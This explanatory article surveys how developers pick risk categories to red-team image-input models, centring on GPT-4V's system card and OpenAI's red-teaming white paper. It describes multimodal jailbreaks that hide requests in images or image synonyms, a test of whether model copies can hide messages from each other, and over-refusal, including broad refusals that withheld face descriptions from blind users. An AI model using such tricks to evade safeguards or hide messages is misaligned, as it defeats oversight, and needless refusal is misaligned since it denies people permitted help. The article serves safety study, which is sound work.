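# How AI developers choose which risks to red-team before releasing image-input models

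## What red teaming tests and what a risk category is

An image-input model is an AI model that accepts pictures, usually with text, and answers in text or sometimes with images. The large commercial chat assistants all accept images now, so a user can photograph a rash, a street or a tax form and ask about it. Before releasing such a model, its developer uses red teaming to find faults. In red teaming, people and programs deliberately try to make the model fail or behave harmfully. The practice began in military war games, where one team played the enemy, and came to AI through cybersecurity.

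No team has time to attack everything, so developers organise their tests around risk categories, which are named areas of possible harm, such as medical advice or hate. They then report their safety tests in a system card, which some developers call a model card, published with the model. They usually explain more about what they tested than about why they chose those areas.

The choice of which risks to test matters because testers mostly find faults where they look. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They argue that harmfulness is "constructed through choices about prompts, categories, evaluation metrics, and collaborations". The study excluded work on images. Because 15 of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, it is better evidence of how researchers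 think about red teaming than of what large developers do.

### How a picture and a sentence combine

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design of image-input models. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a visual token. The language model handles text as tokens too (words or pieces of words), and a connecting mechanism lets it use both kinds together. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, estimating which token should come next given the image, the question and what it has written so far.

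The meaning of a request can therefore depend on the combination of text and image. The question "Can I cross now?" and a photo of a red traffic light are each harmless, but "yes" is a dangerous answer to the two together. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images for cases like this. The images in each pair differ only in one small region, which determines whether the request is safe. The researchers asked three openly available models for a safety verdict and, separately, a plain factual question such as whether the light was red. The models answered the factual question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but got both safety verdicts right in only 15 to 28. Misreading the images explains little of that gap, because in 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it had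 correctly reported the detail that made the image unsafe.

Those three models are fairly small, but bigger ones have had the same problem. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models, including commercial ones, on classifying image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was around 90% when the image and the text were each plainly unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when each was safe alone and only the combination was unsafe. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly on text and screens uploaded images separately still has to test these combinations.

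Images also create risks that text alone does not. Geolocation is working out where a photo was taken from what is visible in it. Person identification is naming the person in a photo. Ungrounded inference is drawing a conclusion about a person that the image and text do not support, such as guessing their character from their face. A multimodal jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safety training by placing part of the request in an image. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude version that Microsoft's red team tried. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the same sort of instruction across an image.

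### Red teaming, refusal evaluations and capability tests

Developers don't fully agree on what red teaming covers. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) defines it as adversarial testing for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), a summary of a talk by its researcher Lama Ahmad, also includes ordinary use that goes wrong. Microsoft's team tests as both an attacker and an innocent user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harm to the innocent user is probably the worse case. The broader definition seems more useful for images because the person asking about the traffic light is not attacking the system.

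A refusal evaluation is a narrower tool that measures how often a model declines a fixed set of risky requests. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) provides one for image-input models, with 400 prompts in 40 hazard categories, each unsafe only when its picture and text are combined. Because the set is fixed, anyone can run it on two models and compare them, but it can only measure harms that its writers had already thought of.

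If a test counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would score highest. Some test sets therefore measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The evaluation in *SafeRI* (2026) includes XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Reducing over-refusal tends to make a model answer more harmful requests, and vice versa. When Palaskar and colleagues changed the instructions they gave to Google's Gemini 1.5, its refusal rate for borderline requests that deserved an answer fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusal rate for unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

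A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it should. For geolocation, it would record how close the model's guesses are to the true location, while a refusal evaluation would record how often the model declines to guess. A red teamer might pose as a stalker with a photo of someone's balcony and keep rephrasing the request until the model gave a useful answer.

Results from one of these can mislead without the others. Röttger and colleagues found that several open models were "safe by accident", giving no harmful answer because they had not understood the question. One model, xGen-MM, gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts and accidentally safe ones to another 54%. A more capable successor with the same safety training might well give more unsafe answers.

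How much a clean score can prove also depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. A modest fixed test with no failures is strong evidence of safety for frequent harms, but current test sets are too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. If a model gives no unsafe answer to *n* prompts drawn at random, the usual 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 400 prompts that is 0.75%, which still allows 7,500 failures in a million similar requests. Even this limit may not hold in real use, because the people who write test sets do not draw their prompts at random from it.

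### Ways of running a red team

In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and judge the answers. In automated red teaming, a program or another AI model generates the attacks, and often a classifier (a program that sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable) grades the answers. Mixed methods start with attacks that people found by hand and use a model to generate more like them. OpenAI uses all three, according to its white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Automation allows testing at a larger scale, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers have tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that fail.

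Testers can be internal or external. A developer's own staff see the model first and can work on things the company wants to keep secret. Outsiders bring expertise the company lacks, for example in medicine or a region's politics, and have less stake in a good result. The developer may still choose what external testers examine, because it writes their instructions and can include the areas it wants them to cover.

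The developer also decides how specific those instructions are. In open-ended exploration, testers choose what to attack, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when it began this research in 2022. In pre-set testing, the developer chooses the categories beforehand, ideally with a threat model for each, which is a description of who could cause what harm, to whom, and how. Open-ended exploration can find harms that no one had listed, while pre-set testing covers the listed harms more fully and gives results that are easier to compare between models.

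Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Tests on an early version, before the developer has added safeguards, show what the model can do and leave time to respond. These results can become outdated, since later training may remove a fault or add an ability that wasn't tested. An alarming answer reported in a system card may therefore come from a version the public never used. Tests on a near-final version show whether the safeguards hold, but redesigning the model is expensive by then.

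### From a finding to a repeatable test

Suppose a tester shows a model a photo of a stranger and gets it to call the stranger untrustworthy. The tester records the image, the prompt, the answer, the category and a severity rating. In the process that Ahmad and colleagues describe, staff then check whether an existing policy covers the answer and, if so, whether the answer violates it. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.

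If the developer wants to keep checking for the fault, a language model can rewrite the tester's prompts into hundreds or thousands of variants, with different wording or a different setting. An automatic grader then marks the tested model's answer to each variant, and the developer can easily rerun the whole set on every later version. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, its image generator, after open-ended testing exposed gaps that included sexual content, self-harm imagery and pictures suited to misinformation. GPT-4 generated more prompts from the testers' originals, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the ones that broke policy.

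Each step can go wrong. A large set of prompts may test only one idea, and several people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warned about sets whose prompts differ by only a few words. Grading is a bigger weakness. Röttger and colleagues had people label 4,000 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe 97.4% of the time, but none of the automatic graders they tried was very accurate. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust AI graders to spot hate speech but trust them much less to judge medical answers, which need a specialist. Hate speech is therefore easier to grade automatically than medical advice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suspect that this kind of convenience affects which risks get attention. They think current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have already caused public controversy.

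Red-teaming results are often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader judged successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are invalid because the studies count different things. Some studies allow one try per request, while others allow many and keep the best result. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try will work at least once in 50 tries about 39% of the time against the same model.

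### Four kinds of risk category

The label on a category can refer to quite different sorts of thing.

| What the category names | Example | What testers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| A harm | Hate | Does the model produce or endorse hateful material? |
| A use | Medical advice | Would someone who relied on the model for this come to harm? |
| A capability | Geolocation | How well can the model do this, and whom would that help? |
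| A method of attack | Multimodal jailbreak | Does the trick get past the safety training, whatever the request? |

Microsoft's scheme separates techniques, such as jailbreaks, from impacts, such as harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working back to the techniques that could cause it. Most lists separate their categories less clearly. Palaskar and colleagues include jailbreaks among their 15 "harm categories", alongside hate speech and self-harm. The sample list in OpenAI's white paper includes medicine, tool use, violence and persuasiveness.

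A mixed list works for assigning testers, since a doctor and a jailbreak specialist need different briefs, but it makes developers hard to compare. If a tester hides a hateful request in an image, one company may file the result under hate and another under jailbreaks. A company with no jailbreak category may have skipped jailbreaks, or may have tried them in every other category. What counts as a pass also varies. A model should decline a request for hateful material, but a model that declines every medical question fails many of the people who asked. Readers can therefore tell very little about how much a developer tested from the number of categories on its list.

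AI red teaming still lacks common terms. In April 2025, two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, registered a joint project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, whose scope includes definitions and terminology (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification was still in development in March 2026.

### What to ask of each release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research, found that the purpose of a red-teaming exercise was often vague. It offered a bank of questions for planning and reporting an exercise, but a shorter set of questions is enough to examine how a developer chose its risk categories.

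- Who chose them: the developer's own staff, outside experts, or a regulator or standards body whose list the developer took over?
- From what evidence did they choose? It might be early tests of the model, complaints about an older one, an existing content policy, or a guess about how people will use the new feature.
- What did they leave out, and did it cause trouble after release?
- What reason did the developer itself give?

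The last of these needs the most care, because it is easy to supply a reason that the developer never stated. A company might skip geolocation because it judged the marginal risk (the risk a new model or feature adds to what was already possible) to be low. It might equally have run out of time or not thought of it. Unless the company has given its reason, any explanation is an outsider's inference.

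## GPT-4V in 2023: six areas for outside experts

GPT-4V was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model that could read images. OpenAI finished training it in 2022, let selected outsiders try it from March 2023, and began adding it to ChatGPT on September 25 of that year, the same day it published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). Newer models replaced GPT-4V long ago, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the card still matters because OpenAI's later tests built on it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, cites it as prior work and keeps ungrounded inferences as a category.

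When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most people could use it only with text, and OpenAI declared image capabilities "explicitly out of scope" in that month's safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The company then spent six months studying how image input changed the model's risks.

### What early users asked for

Some of the earliest evidence came from blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4V to describe photos from a user's phone. Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind users with sighted volunteers, worked on the tool with OpenAI. Nearly 200 people tested it between March and early August 2023. *Introducing: Be My AI* (2023) reports that they had given feedback on over 10,000 sessions by August 7. Be My Eyes then began admitting people from its waiting list. OpenAI reported that by September there were 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions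 a day. Be My Eyes reported over 19,000 testers in *Announcing 'Be My AI,' Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023), perhaps because it counted at a different date.

The testers worried most about basic mistakes that the model stated with confidence. It told one tester about a dish that was not on the menu. It described nonexistent buttons on a remote control to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, according to the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* (2023). Such errors became rarer and less serious during the pilot. Even so, Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer. A blind user often can't check the description against the picture, so a confident error can do harm even when nobody is attacking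 the system.

OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other people early access over three months. It sampled their traffic from July and August to study three uses: identifying people, getting medical advice, and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "who is this?". On closer analysis, OpenAI found requests for diagnoses, treatments, and advice on taking medicines, along with several privacy concerns. It paid particular attention to biased answers, pictures of children, and guesses about the mood or health of people in photos. It also looked at prompts like "solve this puzzle" to see how common CAPTCHA requests were.

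Outsiders can learn only a little from the 20% figure, because it includes many harmless questions and OpenAI gave no separate figures for medical, identity or CAPTCHA requests. The traffic dates from the last three months before launch, while in the card's acknowledgements OpenAI thanks its outside experts for testing "at early stages of development". The traffic therefore probably influenced the safeguards more than it influenced what the experts examined. OpenAI says the data helped it refine its "evaluations, models, and system". Pictures of children also drew attention in the traffic, but the card lists no evaluations about them.

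### How the list of six came about

The six published areas are scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation risks, hateful content, and visual vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists 25 outside testers, but OpenAI did not disclose who tested what, for how long or with what instructions. They include Paul Röttger, who later led the work on the MSTS test set, and Lauren Kahn, who had tested the text version of GPT-4 for ways it might raise the risk of unintentional conflict between countries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) that Kahn spent about ten hours testing that version directly.

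The GPT-4 system card best explains how OpenAI chose its areas, since the GPT-4V tests built on that work. OpenAI began with a hypothesis about which areas might be riskiest, tested those and adjusted as it went. It engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, law, education and nuclear risk. It chose the areas partly because earlier AI systems had shown problems there and partly because users were becoming more interested in them. OpenAI admitted biases in its choice of testers, who tended to have advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and said its way of finding them probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

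Ahmad and colleagues later described OpenAI's general practice similarly, saying that internal teams usually set the first priorities and outside testers then broaden or sharpen them. This suggests that the GPT-4V areas came about in the same way, but OpenAI never gave a separate account of them.

OpenAI wrote that it had focused on six areas where it received "especially useful red teamer feedback", so it chose the list at least partly after seeing the results. Experts might have tested other risks and found nothing worth reporting, and readers could not tell those risks from ones that nobody had tested. Visual vulnerabilities, in particular, looks more like a heading for assorted findings than an area OpenAI assigned beforehand. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), was even vaguer, mentioning red teaming "in domains such as extremism and scientific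 proficiency".

Other material OpenAI published around the same time makes some gaps in the six areas easier to see. In September 2023 it invited applications to a standing Red Teaming Network, intended to replace one-off recruitment before each big release. OpenAI (2023) wanted experts in fields including biometrics, privacy, child safety and linguistics, none of which is one of the six areas. In the launch announcement, it advised users who don't write in English against using ChatGPT to transcribe text from images, because the model did badly with some other languages, especially those in non-Roman scripts. This known weakness would affect a very large number of people, but the card mentions it only as something to improve. Members of the new network would often work under non-disclosure agreements, so the public would still depend on OpenAI to learn what they had tested.

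### Scientific proficiency and the exclusion of weapons

GPT-4V could extract complex information from very specialised diagrams in scientific papers. In some cases it also understood advanced research in recent papers and critically assessed their claims. But it made basic reading errors. It sometimes merged two labels that were close together in a diagram into a meaningless term, and it could miss letters, mathematical symbols, positions and the meaning of colours.

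OpenAI warned that a model with improved but imperfect scientific ability might seem useful for tasks such as making illicit chemicals. Testers got GPT-4V to give information on synthesising isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, and the example instructions OpenAI published were wrong. The model misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine when shown their chemical structures, although it occasionally recognised a poisonous mushroom correctly. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model to identify dangerous compounds or foods. The company described no safeguard specific to science, but the model's general training against giving illicit advice presumably covered some of the same requests.

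A footnote to the list of six areas explains why some related risks that the GPT-4 card had assessed were not a key focus for GPT-4V. These were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model's interaction with other systems, and its potential for self-replication. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas" and that "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities". This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that image input adds, and readers can test it because OpenAI stated it.

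In the inherited assessment, testers put the same weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, and was most likely to help people without scientific training. Its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use, especially when they were long, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The assessment covered only text, so it can't show how much images add to the risk.

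OpenAI could have supported the footnote by asking the same weapons questions with and without pictures, much as it had compared GPT-4 with search engines. It reported no such comparison, and its scientific findings are mixed. The isotonitazene answer was a recipe for an opioid, not a weapons plan, and may not have depended on an image. The misread chemical structures suggest that pictures would not have helped a would-be poisoner much. But someone who can't understand a specialised diagram could now show it to the model and ask about it, which was impossible with text alone.

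The exclusion was probably reasonable for GPT-4V, which overlooked mathematical symbols. But OpenAI stated its reason as a fact about image input in general, when the available evidence was only about GPT-4V's poor ability to read images. Applying the same argument to a model that reads diagrams well would require new evidence.

### Medical advice

Early users were already asking GPT-4V for diagnoses and treatments, so medical advice was an obvious category to test. Testers with medical training took the perspectives of both laypeople seeking advice and medical professionals. They considered accuracy, bias and whether the model took context into account.

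Outside experts found that GPT-4V could interpret a medical image correctly once and then get the same question wrong. One published example concerns the convention that doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body. A model that doesn't follow this convention can describe a real problem but place it on the wrong side, which OpenAI called very dangerous.

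OpenAI responded by warning that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function and for replacing professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. Its usage policies at the time already prohibited using its models to offer health advice. But the card includes no refusal evaluation for medical questions and doesn't report how often the answers were right. The traffic sample had shown that people would keep asking such questions, and their main protection was a warning in a document few of them would read.

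Independent tests later supported the warning. *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* found that GPT-4V correctly diagnosed 76 of 216 scans, or 35.2%. Its accuracy was 66.7% for X-rays, 36.4% for CT scans and 9.1% for ultrasound. It was right about 35 of the 105 normal scans. It missed the gallstones in one patient's CT scan and reported a torn spleen with internal bleeding.

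The model appeared to do much better in another study, in which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave it a quiz for health professionals. It chose the right diagnosis with high accuracy, but physicians found mistakes in how it described the images and explained its answers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *AI model scored well on medical diagnostic quiz* (2024). The quiz included a short text summary of each patient, which may account for much of the difference. A developer that measured only final answers on such a quiz could easily have concluded that the model read medical images well.

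### Stereotyping and ungrounded inferences

Early versions of GPT-4V would often answer questions that a photo cannot settle, such as which of two strangers is more dangerous. When testers asked the model to choose between several options and explain its choice, the explanations often revealed stereotypes. Open-ended questions did too. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on body weight and body positivity, which the question had not mentioned.

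OpenAI treated these answers as a risk because they can reinforce biases and can be inaccurate. It decided that the model should refuse such requests when they concerned people. To train the model to refuse, the company took prompts from the red-teaming campaign, had people review them and added them to the training data. One prompt pairs a photo of a person with a question about their personality type, and the desired answer is a one-line refusal. The link between a tester's finding and a change in the model is clearer here than in the other five areas.

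After training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal evaluation. The company did not publish the number of prompts or make clear whether they differed in kind from those in the training data. If OpenAI had drawn 100 prompts at random, a perfect score would still allow a true failure rate as high as about 3%. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be concise, and the share that were rose from 7.5% to 50%.

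OpenAI called its approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. Refusing all such questions is attractive when a model can't reliably distinguish a fair inference from a prejudiced one. For instance, a uniform can be good evidence of someone's job, but a face is not. A blanket refusal also means the model will decline some questions whose answers are visible in the picture.

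### Disinformation

OpenAI justified this category mainly by citing earlier studies of people. In these studies, readers were more likely to believe statements, true or false, when a picture accompanied them. Readers also falsely recalled invented headlines shown with a photo, and posts with images attracted more engagement. GPT-4 could already write realistic, targeted text, and GPT-4V could fit that text to a particular image. Someone could therefore create a fake picture with an image generator and have GPT-4V write a story to go with it.

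This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the research concerns how pictures affect an audience, and a propagandist could already have put GPT-4's text beside any photo. GPT-4V could tailor the text to the photo without a person describing it first, which saves some work, particularly at scale. It is not obvious that disinformation belonged on the list under the marginal-risk standard that OpenAI applied to weapons. OpenAI did not explain why it treated the two differently, but the reason may simply be that testers produced striking examples.

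Red teamers also tested the model as a tool against disinformation by asking it to spot false claims in images. The results were inconsistent and may have depended on how well known and how recent the claim was. OpenAI advised against using the model to check whether something is true. It announced no new safeguard against disinformation and wrote that a proper assessment would have to consider who was spreading the material, how widely, and whether protections such as watermarks were in place. These factors would be part of a threat model, which the system card doesn't provide for disinformation.

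### Hateful content and visual vulnerabilities

GPT-4V usually refused when a user typed the name of a well-known hate group, but it sometimes accepted prompts with lesser-known names or symbols. It could also write a song or poem praising certain hate figures or groups when given a picture of them with no name in the text. Images change this risk because a filter that searches the text for forbidden names would miss such a request.

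Refusing every question about extremist symbols would not solve the problem, because many people who ask about a symbol want to know what it means. The model could also give these people incomplete answers. It correctly explained the medieval history of the Templar Cross but omitted that hate groups in the US had adopted it. OpenAI described hateful content as a "dynamic, challenging problem". It released the model with refusals for some obviously harmful requests and acknowledged that it had not covered all of them.

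The visual vulnerabilities area covers faults in how the model handled images of any subject, rather than a particular harm or use. In the published example, testers showed the model the flags of US states and asked which state to move to. It favoured whichever flag came first, and its recommendation changed when the testers reversed the order. The advice is harmless, but the same fault could matter if an employer uploaded photos of several job applicants' documents. OpenAI expected to discover many more such faults through wide use and planned to work on them in later models. This is the only one of the six areas in which the testers' example involves nothing anyone would want the model to refuse.

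### What OpenAI measured itself

The six areas do not include several risks that people now associate with image-input models, such as person identification, geolocation, CAPTCHA solving and multimodal jailbreaks. OpenAI measured these itself. It did not explain why it divided the work this way, but Ahmad and colleagues later wrote that the choice between human testers and standard evaluations depends on how mature and trustworthy the evaluations are. That would fit this division, because a program can check whether a model has correctly named a celebrity or solved a CAPTCHA, but a person has to judge whether a poem praises an extremist.

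| Internal test | Material | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Person identification | Photos of celebrities, members of Congress and employees | Over 98% refusal, with accuracy reduced to 0% |
| Ungrounded inference | Questions about people that a photo usually can't answer | 100% refusal |
| Illicit advice | Requests for help with illicit behaviour | 97.2% refusal |
| Text in screenshots | Text prompts that the model should refuse, turned into images | 100% refusal by the model and refusal system together |
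| CAPTCHA solving | Public CAPTCHA datasets | No figure |
| Geolocation | Public datasets of location images | Usually no more precise than the city |

The screenshot tests covered the crudest kind of multimodal jailbreak. Programs that search a user's text for known jailbreaks can't detect the same words in a picture. OpenAI therefore converted a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether attacks it had already addressed in text would work as images. It also converted an existing refusal test into screenshots, and the launch system met OpenAI's internal target of refusing everything in that test. Part of this protection came from software outside the model, which extracted any writing from an uploaded image so that a moderation program could score it for harmful content.

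In a subtler test, OpenAI replaced individual words with pictures, which it called image synonyms. It wanted to stop users from splitting a harmful request into a harmless sentence and a harmless picture. To build training examples, it asked GPT-4 to pick the two most harmful short phrases in a text prompt, then replaced each with an image from the web. A picture of a knife might stand for "kill". People then removed poor examples, and OpenAI varied the background instructions that accompanied the rest. It extended its text tests for self-harm, erotic material and violence to images in the same way.

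After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The share of refusals in the short style OpenAI wanted rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

Both techniques start from attacks already known in text, so they are good for checking whether those attacks work again through images but are unlikely to discover one that works only visually. If OpenAI used image synonyms to teach refusal and similar ones to measure it, the score would partly reflect practice with that particular trick. The card does not include a result from testers who were free to invent their own visual jailbreaks.

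To test person identification, OpenAI used three public datasets of well-known people, and photos of its own employees to stand in for private individuals. Before OpenAI restricted it, the model could name mainly public figures. The Deccan Herald reported that, according to OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal, the model recognised the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other staff. Agarwal also warned that it might give the wrong name to someone about to become famous. The risk was therefore both exposing people and confusing them with others. OpenAI blocked the ability, although it could have argued that the marginal risk was small because specialised face-search tools such as Clearview AI and PimEyes were already more comprehensive.

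OpenAI treated CAPTCHA solving and geolocation more mildly, describing both as signs of useful intelligence as well as causes for concern. It reported no refusal rate for either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, got the tool to decode a CAPTCHA in 2023, and its answer included a remark that such puzzles exist to keep out bots. OpenAI recognised that this ability could let AI systems "interact with systems intended for human use". This is in some tension with its footnote, which listed system interaction among the topics it said images did little to change.

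Geolocation was a concern because someone might use the model to find a person who did not want to be found. OpenAI was reassured that the model could generally identify a city but not an exact place. However, if the test questions asked only for the city, they could not have shown how much closer the model might get. The reassurance was also temporary, because by 2025 users of OpenAI's o3 model were getting much more precise locations.

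### Blind users and the question of faces

The safeguards for images of people were disputed before GPT-4V's public release. During the pilot, Be My AI stopped describing people's faces to Mosen and showed a message that they had been obscured for privacy. Mosen objected that a blind person should have the same access to information as a sighted one. Some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had early access to the same technology, saw a similar message about a "privacy blur".

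Be My Eyes took up the complaint in its statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 18, 2023). It distinguished facial identification, which it agreed raised complicated legal questions, from basic description. Without descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. OpenAI largely accepted this argument. It wrote in the card that testers were asking for information a sighted person gets by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror, and mentioned their "many impassioned comments."

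OpenAI's reasons for caution included privacy, privacy law and the possibility of biased descriptions. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint, and the people in a blind user's photo have usually not been asked. OpenAI also worried about what the tool would say about a person's gender or emotional state. It had tested the model on public sets of face photos and found that it recognised gender, race and age with similar accuracy across groups. It still blocked most requests about such traits, reasoning that equal accuracy does not prevent harm when someone misuses the answers.

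OpenAI compromised by treating Be My Eyes differently from ChatGPT. It said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces and people without naming them. ChatGPT would be significantly limited in making direct statements about people, although users could still discuss an image that had someone in the background. According to David Redmond, face descriptions returned soon after the September statement, when he was about to go live on a podcast about their absence. The chief executive of Be My Eyes confirmed to Redmond that the feature was working but did not explain what had changed.

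This dispute revealed a drawback of refusals that OpenAI's figures could not show, because the card has no measure of over-refusal. Complaints from blind testers provided some of the missing evidence. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and left open questions such as whether a model should identify a public figure like Alan Turing from a photo and whether blind users should get special consideration.

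## OpenAI's written procedure and the GPT-4o campaign

OpenAI described its general method for choosing test areas in November 2024, in the white paper by Ahmad and colleagues. The paper is the fullest public account by any developer of how it decides what outside testers should attack. It draws on campaigns going back to DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, so it mostly describes practices the company already had. It came out three months after the system card for GPT-4o, the model whose testing best illustrates the method.

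### Four inputs and a question

OpenAI begins with threat modelling, before outside testers start work. Ahmad and colleagues name four things that this stage can take into account:

- **Expected capability gains.** Early evaluations may suggest where the new model will be stronger than the last one. If it reads small print in photos much better, privacy might move up the list.
- **Known policy problems.** These are areas where earlier models broke the company's content rules.
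- **Context.** The paper mentions "relevant contextual considerations" without explaining them. An approaching election would presumably count.
- **Expected uses.** If OpenAI expects people to photograph their medicines, it has a reason to test medical advice.

Each area should then "ideally" come with a question or starting hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For privacy, one answer is that a stalker could use an image-reading model to find the home of someone in a photo. The words "or what" allow for harm that nobody intends. In medicine, for example, the model might misread the dose on a label and harm a patient. A tester would try disguising and rephrasing the stalker's request, and would check the model's accuracy on blurry photos of labels.

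All four inputs depend on what the company already knows or expects. Someone outside the company has to identify any risk that fits none of them, so the order in which people join the process matters.

### Staff first, outsiders second

Staff set the first priorities because they know how the company built the model and see the early results before anyone else. The paper gives examples of outsiders then adding to the list. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built further tests of whether one copy of a model could hide a message that another could read. Testers of DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. The paper gives no example of outsiders persuading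 the company to drop an area.

OpenAI's first priorities also influence whom it invites. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who knew about misleading images and about bias in how pictures represent people. For o1, a later model that reasons at length before answering, the areas included jailbreaks, attack planning, the natural sciences and AI research.

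The contrast between GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 makes sense because a system that writes code and one that draws pictures will fail in different ways. An image-input model falls somewhere between them. It can explain a photo of laboratory equipment and judge a photo of a stranger, so testing it calls for both a chemist and someone who studies bias. The paper doesn't explain how OpenAI would put together a team for such a model. If the first plan leaves out experts in face recognition, for example, the outsiders who do join are less likely to add that topic later.

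### What testers can reach

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access for testers, from a model without safeguards to the finished product. A model without safeguards can be awkward to use, may need extra engineering to run, and may not show everything the later version can do. Only the finished product includes all the monitoring and enforcement that users will encounter, but it has already been released to them by the time testers can use it.

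The interface also affects which risks testers can examine. Testers may use the consumer app, an API, or a special tool that shows several answers side by side. The app is closest to ordinary use, while the API lets a tester run many prompts quickly. A campaign could list a risk category that testers have no practical way to examine, for instance if their version of the model doesn't accept images.

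### Findings that no policy covers

When no existing policy covers a finding, staff have to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. OpenAI's policies come from several sources, including its usage policies for customers, the categories in its moderation software, and the Model Spec, a document about how its models should act. OpenAI enforces some of these rules by monitoring accounts, so a tester can't always tell from a single answer whether a rule is being enforced.

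Existing policy therefore helps determine which areas OpenAI tests, and it is also the first standard that staff apply to the results. Ahmad and colleagues reduce this circularity by insisting that red teaming should also look for problems that existing policy doesn't cover, including poor service for some groups of users. They acknowledge that outside testers and OpenAI may disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI makes the final decision, and the paper doesn't commit it to publishing such disagreements.

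### A sample list without images

The white paper's appendix has 16 sample areas, each with questions for testers:

- natural sciences, software, cybersecurity, and AI research and development
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and dangerous planning
- medicine, law and privacy
- politics, persuasiveness, controversial questions, and bias and fairness
- violence and self-harm
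- tool use, and situational awareness or autonomous replication (whether a model understands its own situation or can copy itself)

None of these is specific to images, and none of the published questions mentions a picture. The privacy question, whether a model can reveal private information, would cover identifying people and geolocation if a tester thought of them. The medical questions concern overconfidence and invented citations, so they would not lead a tester to check whether the model confuses the left and right sides of a scan, as GPT-4V did.

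OpenAI calls the list illustrative and wants testers to help shape the questions. Organising tests by harm is also reasonable, since bad medical advice is dangerous whether the patient typed a symptom or photographed it. But this approach requires someone to remember to try images in every area, and the appendix includes no reminder to do so.

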